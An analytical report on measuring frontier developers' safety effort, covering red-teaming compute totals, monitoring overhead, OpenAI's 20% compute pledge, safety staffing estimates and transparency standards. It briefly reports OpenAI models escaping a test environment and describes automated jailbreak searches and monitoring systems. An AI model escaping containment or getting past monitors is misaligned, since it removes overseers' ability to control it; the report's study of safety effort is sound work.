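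Six weeks is 42 days, so if the forecasters are right, the delay postpones the danger by only 5–7% of its own length. Their estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive. How well prepared Anthropic will be by then depends on what its staff do in the meantime. Anthropic could truthfully report a six-week delay for safety whether 100 people worked on safety for all 30 business days, which would be 3,000 days of work, or ten people did, which would be 300.

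## What computing and spending figures show

Programs now do much of the searching for jailbreaks, so OpenAI also reports some of its safety effort in computing time. The total it reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was less than a third of the total it reported for GPT-5.6 in July. These figures don't establish whether OpenAI cut its automated testing by that much, or at all.

### OpenAI's two totals

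For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. The figure appears in the card's opening summary, among the six things OpenAI considered most important to know, and again in the section on safeguards. The methods included reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking program when an attack works, and "test-time search", which uses extra computing power to find an attack without retraining the attacker.

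OpenAI estimated that "one measured portion" of its automated red teaming for Astra took 200,000 hours. This figure appears only deep in the card, not in its opening overview or in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page that presents the same points. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the card, calls the automated red teaming of GPT-5.6 "intensive" but gives no computing total for Astra.

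| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A100-equivalent GPU-hours | Over 700,000 | About 200,000 |
| Part of the automated search | Apparently all of it | "One measured portion" |
| Whose computing counts | Not stated | Only the model under attack |
| Place in the card | Opening summary and safeguards section | Safeguards section |

The Astra total leaves out the computing used by the attacking programs and by other models that helped them. It also leaves out every search that OpenAI didn't measure. Let *p* be the share of the search that OpenAI measured, and let *a* be the hours that attackers and helpers used for each hour used by Astra. If *a* was the same throughout the search, then:

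full total = 200,000 × (1 + *a*) / *p*

OpenAI doesn't publish what share of the search it measured or how much computing the attackers used relative to Astra. If it measured the whole search and the attackers used a quarter as much computing as Astra, the total is 250,000 hours. If it measured half the search and the attackers used three-quarters as much computing as Astra, the total is 700,000 hours, the same as the figure for GPT-5.6. If it measured a quarter of the search and the attackers used as much computing as Astra, the total is 1.6 million hours.

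The scope of the GPT-5.6 figure is also unclear. If its 700,000 hours include the attackers, and *a* was again 0.75, the model under attack used 400,000 of them. The comparable fall would then be from 400,000 to 200,000 hours, not counting the parts of the Astra search that OpenAI didn't measure.

OpenAI may also have been getting more testing out of each hour of computing by September. Better attackers, such as a model called GPT-Red, let it test more effectively with the same amount of computing, but OpenAI doesn't say how much better they are. They would have to find flaws 3.5 times as fast to find as many in 200,000 hours as the earlier attackers would in 700,000. The hours needed for the same number of attacks also depend on the model under attack, because a larger model needs more computing for each word it writes, while a model that solves a task in fewer words needs less.

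GPT-Red took a lot of computing to build. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, it learned by attacking a group of defending models, which were rewarded for resisting. OpenAI used some of its largest computing runs for this training. A total that counts only the testing of Astra leaves out this training, even though it is one reason the testing took fewer resources.

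Suppose that training an attacker takes 1 million GPU-hours and reduces the computing needed to test each new model from 700,000 GPU-hours to 200,000. For the first model, the developer uses 1.2 million GPU-hours instead of 700,000, but a reader who sees only the testing total would think its effort had dropped by 71%. After the second model, both approaches have used 1.4 million GPU-hours, and from the third model on, the developer has used less in total than it would have without the attacker.

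Weaker signs suggest that the search for Astra was smaller. OpenAI described GPT-5.6's safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release, but doesn't make that claim in Astra's overview. It also moved the total out of the summary, as a company choosing its most flattering figures would do if the total had fallen. But OpenAI had more urgent news to put there, since Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk policy. It also explained the limits of the 200,000 figure much more carefully than those of the 700,000 figure, which is unusual for a company only trying to look good.

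OpenAI had already reported the larger figure, "over 700,000" hours, in the card for GPT-5.6's preview period, when it promised to keep running automated red teaming. The July card for the full release gives the same figure. Either the later searches were small or nobody updated the total, so readers can't tell from the publication date which period the figure covers.

OpenAI's next card came out on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven points in the card's overview, and none is a total of GPU-hours. One is that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in testing, which led OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse. The overview doesn't state how much searching it took to find this problem.

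### What the searches found

The most effective universal jailbreak found in the GPT-5.6 search left the model's abilities almost intact. OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

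The automated search used 700,000 GPU-hours and clearly found something worth fixing, but it wasn't exhaustive. The UK AI Security Institute still produced universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, so a few skilled people can find attacks that the programs missed.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 with fewer reported hours. It refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI points out that the prompts were designed to break earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes the improvement more convincing. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and it added new protections in response.

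### How large 700,000 hours is

The conversions below aren't OpenAI's. They start from its total and from Nvidia's published chip speeds.

A month of 30 days has 720 hours, so 700,000 hours is the work of about 970 A100s running for a month. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format commonly used to train AI models. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour gives an upper limit for the whole search:

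700,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 operations

Chips rarely reach their top speed because they often have to wait for data, especially when a model is writing text rather than learning from it. The share of top speed they achieve is called utilisation, and OpenAI doesn't publish it for these searches.

There is no official figure for the computing used to train GPT-5.6 or Astra. One reference point is the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, citing Fortune, reports that the first stage of Astra's training used more than 100,000 GPUs. That report is second-hand, and the length of the run isn't public. If 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would have done about 3 × 10^26 operations.

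| Utilisation during the search | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Share of 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.9 × 10^23 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.9 × 10^22 | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The search comes to less than 1% of a frontier training run in every row. Even at full utilisation, the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for the search to reach 10% of the smaller comparison figure.

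OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that anyone can download, took 2.1 million hours on H100s. Comparing chip-hours avoids the problem of utilisation but requires a conversion rate between H100s and A100s. Measured by top speed, an H100 equals about 3.2 A100s, so the GPT-5.6 search used about a tenth as much computing as this training run. Measured by how fast the chips move data in and out of memory, which often matters more when a model is writing text, an H100 equals only about 1.6 A100s, so the search used about a fifth as much. OpenAI doesn't give its conversion rate with either of its red-teaming totals.

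At the first exchange rate, the whole GPT-5.6 search used the equivalent of about 220,000 H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could supply that much computing in a little over two hours.

The search would also cost a modest amount. At $1.50 an hour for an A100, 700,000 hours would cost $1.05 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect the cheapest AAL-2 audit to cost. At $3 an hour, the search would cost $2.1 million. The 5,000 hours that outside testers spent on GPT-5 would have cost $1 million at $200 an hour. The two kinds of testing may therefore cost about the same, although 700,000 hours sounds like far more effort than 5,000. A company may spend less using its own chips than renting them, but chips used for safety are then unavailable for other work.

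A search that uses a small share of computing may still be adequate, because finding a model's weaknesses may take much less computing than training it on an enormous amount of text. But when the share is this small, a developer could run a search several times larger with little effect on its total computing. A search of GPT-5.6 ten times as long would still have taken less than a day on the 100,000-chip cluster.

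### What the totals leave out

Both totals cover only the automated search for jailbreaks. OpenAI also uses computing to measure dangerous capabilities, to check whether a model behaves as intended and to train it to refuse harmful requests. In one test OpenAI describes, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a web browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. In another test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its own staff give the model. OpenAI doesn't give the GPU-hours used for either test.

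Another large effort began after the summer's Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around models in training, which OpenAI calls "high-compute red-teaming". Although this is both safety work and red teaming, a total for jailbreak searches wouldn't include it because it tests the company's own systems.

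Monitoring may well use more computing than any of these tests, because it continues for as long as people use the model. OpenAI announced a stricter monitoring system for its riskiest work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing.

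This 20% is relative to the computing used for the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing. Suppose the company uses 100 units of computing and monitors 30 of them. Monitoring adds 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 106. If the company monitored everything, monitoring would add 20 units, or 16.7% of a total of 120. Readers can't do this calculation for OpenAI because it doesn't publish how much of its work the system covers.

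When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring to nearly all customer work in which the model uses software tools, "with significant compute cost", without giving a figure this time. The rate may be close to 20%, since the new system resembles the internal one, but OpenAI could also have reduced the new system's compute use to run it on so many more tasks.

Such a rate can fall quickly. In its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, Anthropic reported that the safeguards added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In January 2026 it reported a redesigned version that added only about 1%. Measured by computing, Anthropic's effort fell by more than 95%, though the company presented the new version as better protection. Computing for monitoring also depends on the number of customers, so it doubles when twice as many people use a model, even if no one has improved the monitor.

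Pausing training also gives up computing time, though the amount is harder to count. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, including on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and says it restarted that run on August 28. If the two-week pause had left 10,000 chips idle, 3.4 million chip-hours would have gone unused, far more than the GPT-5.6 search took. But the company ran smaller training jobs and safety tests in the meantime, so at least some of the chips were busy, and counting all of those hours as safety effort would include ordinary research.

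### The 20% pledge

OpenAI also made the best-known promise about computing power for safety. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work.

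The words "to date" tied OpenAI's pledge to the computing it had secured by July 2023, so the amount wouldn't grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by then, the pledge would amount to 10,000 chips. If it later had 500,000, it could keep the pledge with 2% of its computing.

"Secured" was also vague, since it could mean only chips already running or also include those a supplier had agreed to deliver later. And OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the 20% over four years. In the example, the team might get 10,000 chips for the whole period, or about 350 million chip-hours, or it might get a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, which is about 88 million chip-hours. A company could provide the smaller amount and still say it had kept its promise.

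Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Their account fits what Leike had said publicly.

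That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

This reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's original announcement in 2023, which described the new team's work as additional to what the company was already doing to make models such as ChatGPT safer. Under the later reading, that existing work could count towards the 20%. If, for example, safety training and monitoring already used 12% of the computing in question, OpenAI would have to give the new team the full 20% under the original announcement, but only 8% under the later reading.

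Outsiders can't check even the broader pledge, because OpenAI publishes neither its total computing power nor the share that goes to safety. The figures in its system cards are little help. If the chips were H100s, a fifth of a 100,000-chip cluster would provide about 46 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours in a month. The GPT-5.6 search would use 1.5% of that. If OpenAI does use a fifth of its computing for safety, nearly all of that must go to work for which it publishes no total.

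### Budgets and accounts

Developers seldom publish what they spend on their own safety work, but they are more willing to announce grants. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for research on aligning systems smarter than people. Grants are easy to count because the money leaves the company, but they show very little about its internal safety budget, which could be ten or a hundred times as large.

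A developer that sells shares to the public has to publish audited accounts, which are more reliable than a number in a system card. American accounting rules require it to report its total spending on research and development, but they don't require a separate line for safety, and safety costs would probably be spread across several categories. Automated red teaming before a launch would usually count as research and development, while monitoring paying customers' conversations would be part of the cost of running the service. Lawyers who deal with safety rules might come under general administration.

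Suppose a company spends $300 million on safety research, $500 million on monitoring and $50 million on compliance, for a total of $850 million. An investor who saw only a safety line within research and development would put its safety effort at $300 million. If the company then made its monitoring cheaper and moved $200 million of the savings into research, that line would rise to $500 million. But its total safety spending would stay the same if it saved exactly $200 million, and would fall if it saved more.

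A new American rule will require listed companies to show how much of each main expense line went on employees' pay and on depreciation of equipment such as chips, starting with financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. The rule sorts costs by what the company bought rather than what the purchase was for, so a GPU used to search for jailbreaks will look the same in the accounts as one used to train the next model.

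## How outsiders estimate safety staffing

Developers almost never publish the size of their safety staff, so outsiders estimate it from professional profiles, job advertisements, research papers, and what insiders say in court or when they resign. For OpenAI, these estimates range from about 25 people to about 450. Most of the difference comes from different rules for who counts as safety staff, rather than from counting mistakes.

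### Team pages and professional profiles

The most direct method is to look people up. A researcher lists a company's known safety teams, searches its website and LinkedIn for their members, removes anyone who has left, and guesses how many of the rest work on safety full-time.

Counts of this kind usually come out too low. Some employees have no public profile, and many at AI companies describe themselves only as "member of technical staff". Engineers who spend a day a week on safety rarely mention it. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because people who leave can be slow to update their profiles. If the search finds *N* names, a share *s* of them have left, and the search reaches a share *v* of the real staff, then:

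actual staff = *N* × (1 − *s*) / *v*

If a search finds 60 names, 10% of them out of date, and reaches 60% of the safety staff, the estimated total is 90. If the search reaches only 30%, the estimate is 180. A researcher can estimate the share of names that are out of date by checking whether people have new jobs, but the share of staff the search reaches is mostly a guess, because it depends on the people the search didn't find.

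Stephen McAleese applied this method to the whole field in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). For each organisation, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and its research, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He arrived at about 600 FTEs in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By his estimates, the largest developers had only 14% of the technical total, with 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He also estimated that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had ten governance staff.

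Readers objected that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low. If the figures were right, METR, with 31 technical staff, would have slightly more safety staff than Google DeepMind, and the UK AI Security Institute, with 50, would have more than Anthropic. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He accepted that he might have underestimated fast-growing companies, and that staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to the total.

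Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 figure above 100. If he keeps finding people he missed in earlier surveys, he is probably still missing some, and the reader suggested that the true number could be 50–100% higher. But part of the rise comes from McAleese's newer model, which assumes that every organisation has always been its current size. It therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption inflates the early figures but isn't evidence that he is missing anyone now, so doubling his figures is probably too large a correction.

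Any survey like this also needs a rule for borderline cases. An earlier estimate, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, included researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety or strategy, but excluded people still training for such work. It put roughly 800 more people in "complementary roles", though it described this number as highly uncertain. Including those roles would make the estimate of the field's size much larger.

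### Job advertisements

Job openings are easier to count than employees, because anyone can copy a company's whole careers page on a given day. To estimate safety staffing, a researcher sorts the openings into categories, works out the share that are for safety, and multiplies the company's total staff by that share. This assumes that safety makes up the same share of existing staff as it does of openings.

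*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026) sorted 3,156 job openings at 25 companies in May 2026 and put 58 of OpenAI's under "Trust & Safety". Those 58 were about 9% of OpenAI's openings. The total was about 670, judging by the paper's figures for OpenAI's hardware jobs (60, or 9%) and its jobs in sales and related work (195, or 29%).

Job openings are an imperfect measure of team size because they also depend on turnover. A team of 20 that loses half its members every year has to advertise ten jobs a year to stay the same size. A team of 50 that loses one member in ten has to advertise only five. An estimate based on advertisements would make the smaller team look twice as large. The method therefore overestimates teams that are growing quickly or losing people, and underestimates stable teams and those that hire through personal contacts. A single advertisement can also fill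 several positions, or stay online after the company has stopped hiring.

Job categories are another source of error. "Trust and safety" often covers fraud, spam and abusive users as well as catastrophic risks, while a job in alignment (making models behave as intended) may be listed under research. Even sales jobs are hard to classify. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* put about 40% of OpenAI's openings in sales and related work, compared with 29% in the May 2026 count. Hiring may have changed between counts, but the definition probably matters too, because the 40% includes engineers whom OpenAI sends to work with customers. If two analysts can differ by 11 percentage points on sales, a 9% figure for safety could easily be several points off.

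### Papers and contributor lists

A researcher can estimate a company's safety staff by collecting its safety papers from a year or two and counting the different authors who listed the company as their employer. This misses most people who work on product safety, since those who build filters, review flagged conversations or test models before launch seldom publish. It also counts people who have left, because a paper can appear months after its authors finished the research.

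These errors can partly cancel out, which makes a bad list look plausible. If a company has 40 safety staff, 15 of whom publish, its recent papers might name those 15, along with six people who have since left and four interns. Counting those names misses 25 staff and wrongly includes ten other people, so the total of 25 is only 15 too low. The count also depends on publication policy. If the company stopped publishing its safety research to keep it from rivals, the count would fall towards zero even if nobody left.

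Publication shares are an even less direct measure of staffing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1–3% of AI publications across the whole field concern safety. That share can't be converted into a share of employees, because one paper may take two people a month and another may take 20 people a year.

Some system cards and technical reports end with a list of contributors, which can include staff who never write papers. Researchers can count the names under the safety headings, but those headings don't always separate safety from other work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, put reinforcement learning and alignment under one heading, which covered both training that made the model safer and training that made it more useful.

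A contributor list tends to overstate FTEs because, like any headcount, it counts each person once, however long they worked. If 30 of the 80 people on a list worked full-time for six months and the other 50 helped for two weeks, the list amounts to about 17 FTEs over a year. The same list may understate the company's total safety staff, because it covers only one model and leaves out people who monitor older models or do long-term research.

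Two incomplete lists can be more useful than one. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same calculation works for names:

estimated staff = names on list A × names on list B / names on both

If a profile search finds 60 safety staff, a contributor list has 50, and 25 people are on both, the search found half of the people on the list. It presumably also found half of all safety staff, so the estimated total is 120.

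The estimate is accurate only if appearing on one list makes a person no more likely to appear on the other. People with prominent roles are probably more likely both to receive credit and to have a detailed profile, which would make the estimate too low. In the example, the search found 35 people who were not on the contributor list. If the search finds only 30% of uncredited staff, there are about 117 of them, and the total is about 167 rather than 120.

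### Olson's count and Kolter's testimony

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, compared staffing at the leading AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). She called her count "a rough estimate" and concluded that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of her column, gives the count as about 373 full-time people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. According to Mentat, she disclosed neither her method nor her definition of a safety role, so this second-hand figure is useful only as a rough indication of scale.

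Mentat also puts about 200 of the safety staff at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, so companies vary widely around the 3.4% average. If both figures are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, roughly double the 80 in McAleese's survey. However, it isn't clear whether the OpenAI figure came from Olson. If it did, it independently supports the number that a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board gave in court two months later, but if Mentat took it from the court case, it isn't additional evidence.

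That board member was Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change from a nonprofit to a business. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an entry in The Verge's live coverage of the trial, carries the number in its headline and lists the groups that Kolter described:

- safety systems, which works on safeguards and evaluations
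- preparedness, which deals with OpenAI's policy for severe risks
- alignment, which helps train models to follow human values
- model policy, which writes the rules for how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

Kolter's testimony gives the closest thing to an official figure for any large developer. He oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, he was under oath, and the other side's lawyers could question him. The oath would have deterred him from inventing a number, but he could still have used a generous definition, and OpenAI had a reason to make its safety work look substantial because its record was under attack in the case. The figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the groups he named. It could be too low for the whole company if engineers in other departments do safety work part-time.

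The Verge's entry doesn't break the 200 down by team, so readers can't tell how many do research and how many write policy or investigate misuse. They also can't tell whether the figure includes contractors or the security staff who protect models from theft.

A figure of 650 safety staff also appears on a wiki, but the wiki's own check found no source for it. The figure has no date, definition or named person attached, so readers can't tell whether it describes a broader group than Kolter's or is wrong.

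| Source | Date | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, whole field | 2025 | Team pages, LinkedIn, research output and a guess | About 600 technical and 500 other FTEs |
| McAleese, OpenAI only | 2025 | Same | 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs |
| Olson, according to Mentat | March 2026 | Undisclosed | About 373 people at four companies |
| Kolter, according to The Verge | May 2026 | Sworn testimony | About 200 people at OpenAI |
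| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | May 2026 | Job advertisements | 58 of about 670 openings at OpenAI |

Kolter's figure for OpenAI is eight times McAleese's. Even if McAleese missed half the people he was trying to count, his total would rise only to 50. New hiring may explain some of the remaining gap, but the main reason is probably that they counted different kinds of staff. McAleese was trying to count people who advance safety research or work on governance, while Kolter included those who build safeguards, run tests and investigate problems for OpenAI's own products.

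Neither figure includes the people who oversee the company's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to supporting Kolter's committee, whose members are all part-time. The group wants OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding and personnel so that outsiders can track them over time.

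### A worked estimate for OpenAI

Together, these sources give a range for May 2026. The estimate starts with OpenAI's total headcount. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Intelligibberish is a small, opinionated website, but its numbers fit Mentat's description of a plan to nearly double the workforce. If OpenAI hired at an even pace, it had about 5,150 employees when Kolter testified.

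A narrow boundary includes only people who work full-time on safety research or governance. The low figure is McAleese's unadjusted 25. For the high figure, assume that he missed half of the staff and that OpenAI's teams then grew for a year at the rates he found across the field, about 21% for technical work and 30% for the rest:

15 × 2 × 1.21 + 10 × 2 × 1.30 ≈ 62

A broad boundary adds everyone who works on safeguards, testing, rules for model behaviour, investigations and abuse by users. Here the low figure is Kolter's 200. The high figure assumes that trust and safety has the same share of OpenAI's staff as of its job openings:

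5,150 × 58/670 ≈ 446

| | Narrow boundary | Broad boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Full-time safety researchers and governance staff | Also staff who build safeguards, test models, write policy and investigate misuse |
| Low estimate | 25 | 200 |
| High estimate | About 60 | About 450 |
| Share of staff | 0.5–1.2% | 3.9–8.7% |

Within each boundary, the high estimate is a little over twice the low one. Across the whole table, the highest figure is 18 times the lowest, so a critic and a defender of OpenAI could each quote a defensible number and give very different impressions of the company. The narrow range suits readers interested in research on controlling future AI systems, while the broad one suits those who want to know how many people could prepare a model for release.

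The estimate of 200 is the best supported in the table because it comes from someone with access to the company, while the estimate of 450 is the weakest because it relies on the assumption that openings reflect existing staff. None of the figures is a strict limit. If 50 of Kolter's 200 people spend only half their time on safety, the total falls to 175 FTEs. Adding security staff or outside content moderators could push the broad estimate past 450.

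The estimate will also go out of date quickly. If OpenAI grows to 8,000 employees, it will need about 310 safety staff to keep the 3.9% share implied by Kolter's figure. Filling all 58 advertised trust and safety jobs, with no departures, would increase the safety staff by 29%, from 200 to 258, but their share of the 8,000 employees would be down to 3.2%.

### Departures as evidence

Former employees can describe teams that outsiders cannot count. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people had once worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left. McAleese's figure of 15 technical researchers a year later is close to this, although he may have drawn on the same public reports of departures.

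Accounts like Kokotajlo's tend to make a decline in safety staffing look steeper than it is, because resignations usually attract more attention than replacements. A company that loses 30 safety staff and hires 50 has 20 more than before, but the public may hear only about the 30 who left. Former employees may also define safety by the work they did, and those who resigned in protest are unlikely to count borderline work as safety.

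OpenAI has lost many of its safety leaders. A July 2026 timeline in Gizmodo starts with Jan Leike's departure and the end of the Superalignment team in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI and later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left that October. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left a year later. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and its head of safety systems announced his departure that July.

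This list is good evidence of turnover among leaders but weak evidence about staff numbers. The Mission Alignment team had only seven members, or 3.5% of Kolter's 200, and OpenAI moved them to other parts of the company, according to Intelligibberish. Whether this reduced the company's safety effort depends on what they do now. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the work of the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams.

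Former staff can also testify under oath. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who joined the AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded it. Her testimony is strong evidence that the team closed, but it can't show how many people worked on safety elsewhere in the company two years later. The article also notes that OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic, which a list of departures would not show.

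David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is unusually relevant to effort figures because he had led the writing of the safety reports that the company publishes with major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led 12 of them in three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

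Robinson mainly criticized how OpenAI works rather than the size of its teams. He told NPR, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the company's "culture is broken". His essay described a trial-and-error method that "guarantees periodic failures", a phrase that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch's report. If he is right, hiring more people to work the same way wouldn't solve the problem.

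He also wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. Rapid growth could explain this as well as high turnover could. If a company grows from 500 employees to 5,000 in three and a half years and nobody leaves, 90% of its staff will have joined during that time.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson previously led transparency work on the safety team, so Kolter's figure of 200 may well include people who write about safety tests as well as people who run them. Both jobs are useful, but only running the tests finds flaws in a model.

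A count of safety staff doesn't show how many launches they have to cover. If a company's safety staff grows by 50% while its number of launches doubles, each launch gets 25% less staff time on average. A reader who saw only the headcount would think the company was taking more care with each model.

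## What a standard report of safety effort would contain

Several groups have drawn up standards for what AI developers and outside evaluators should publish. None covers safety effort in full, but together they include most of the necessary items, such as staff, spending, test runs, days of access and numbers of red-team participants. A standard report would combine these items and add rules for counting them.

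### What existing schemes include

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers company-wide resources best, through its three indicators on computing power, staff and cost. Two more indicators require only the names of outside evaluators. Five of the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed which organisations they had hired to evaluate risks. A company can earn a point for disclosing how long its model took to build, but not for disclosing how many people tested it or for how long.

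Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in transparency, but they had also changed the test, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators the same and making some of the others stricter. Companies' willingness to take part is a clearer sign of decline, since 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

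Under one of the index's scoring rules, a company that lacks information because a supplier holds it can usually still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. A similar rule would suit effort figures well. A developer could write "not recorded" for hours it never counted and "withheld" for hours it counted but won't publish.

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A few of its 28 criteria concern effort. They cover how many times the developer ran a test, who graded the answers or took the test for comparison, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. Other schemes rarely include the last item, but it is useful because a company that gets its results the night before a launch is unlikely to act on them.

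*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the checklist with reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by the best report, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. In the Gemini report, no test met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria, even in part. The checklist didn't exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the gaps show what developers leave out when they have no common list to follow.

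Small details of method can change what a result means. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, where a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A count of test runs would be of little use to a reader who didn't know which version the developer ran.

STREAM and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) both leave out red teaming. This is a large gap, because most of the effort figures that developers publish are about red teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published the NAAIMES document as guidance for outside evaluators.

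AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists it under a full title that begins "Minimum Operating Conditions". Its guideline of 20 business days is for the length of access, not the number of people an evaluator assigns. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, doesn't let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something dangerous, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Developers could do the same when they withhold confidential parts of a report on effort.

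*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published test results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and shows what information is missing from them. Its four main measures are reproducibility, completeness, comparability and who reported the result, so it doesn't measure effort directly. But its findings show why a report needs to identify who did the work. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

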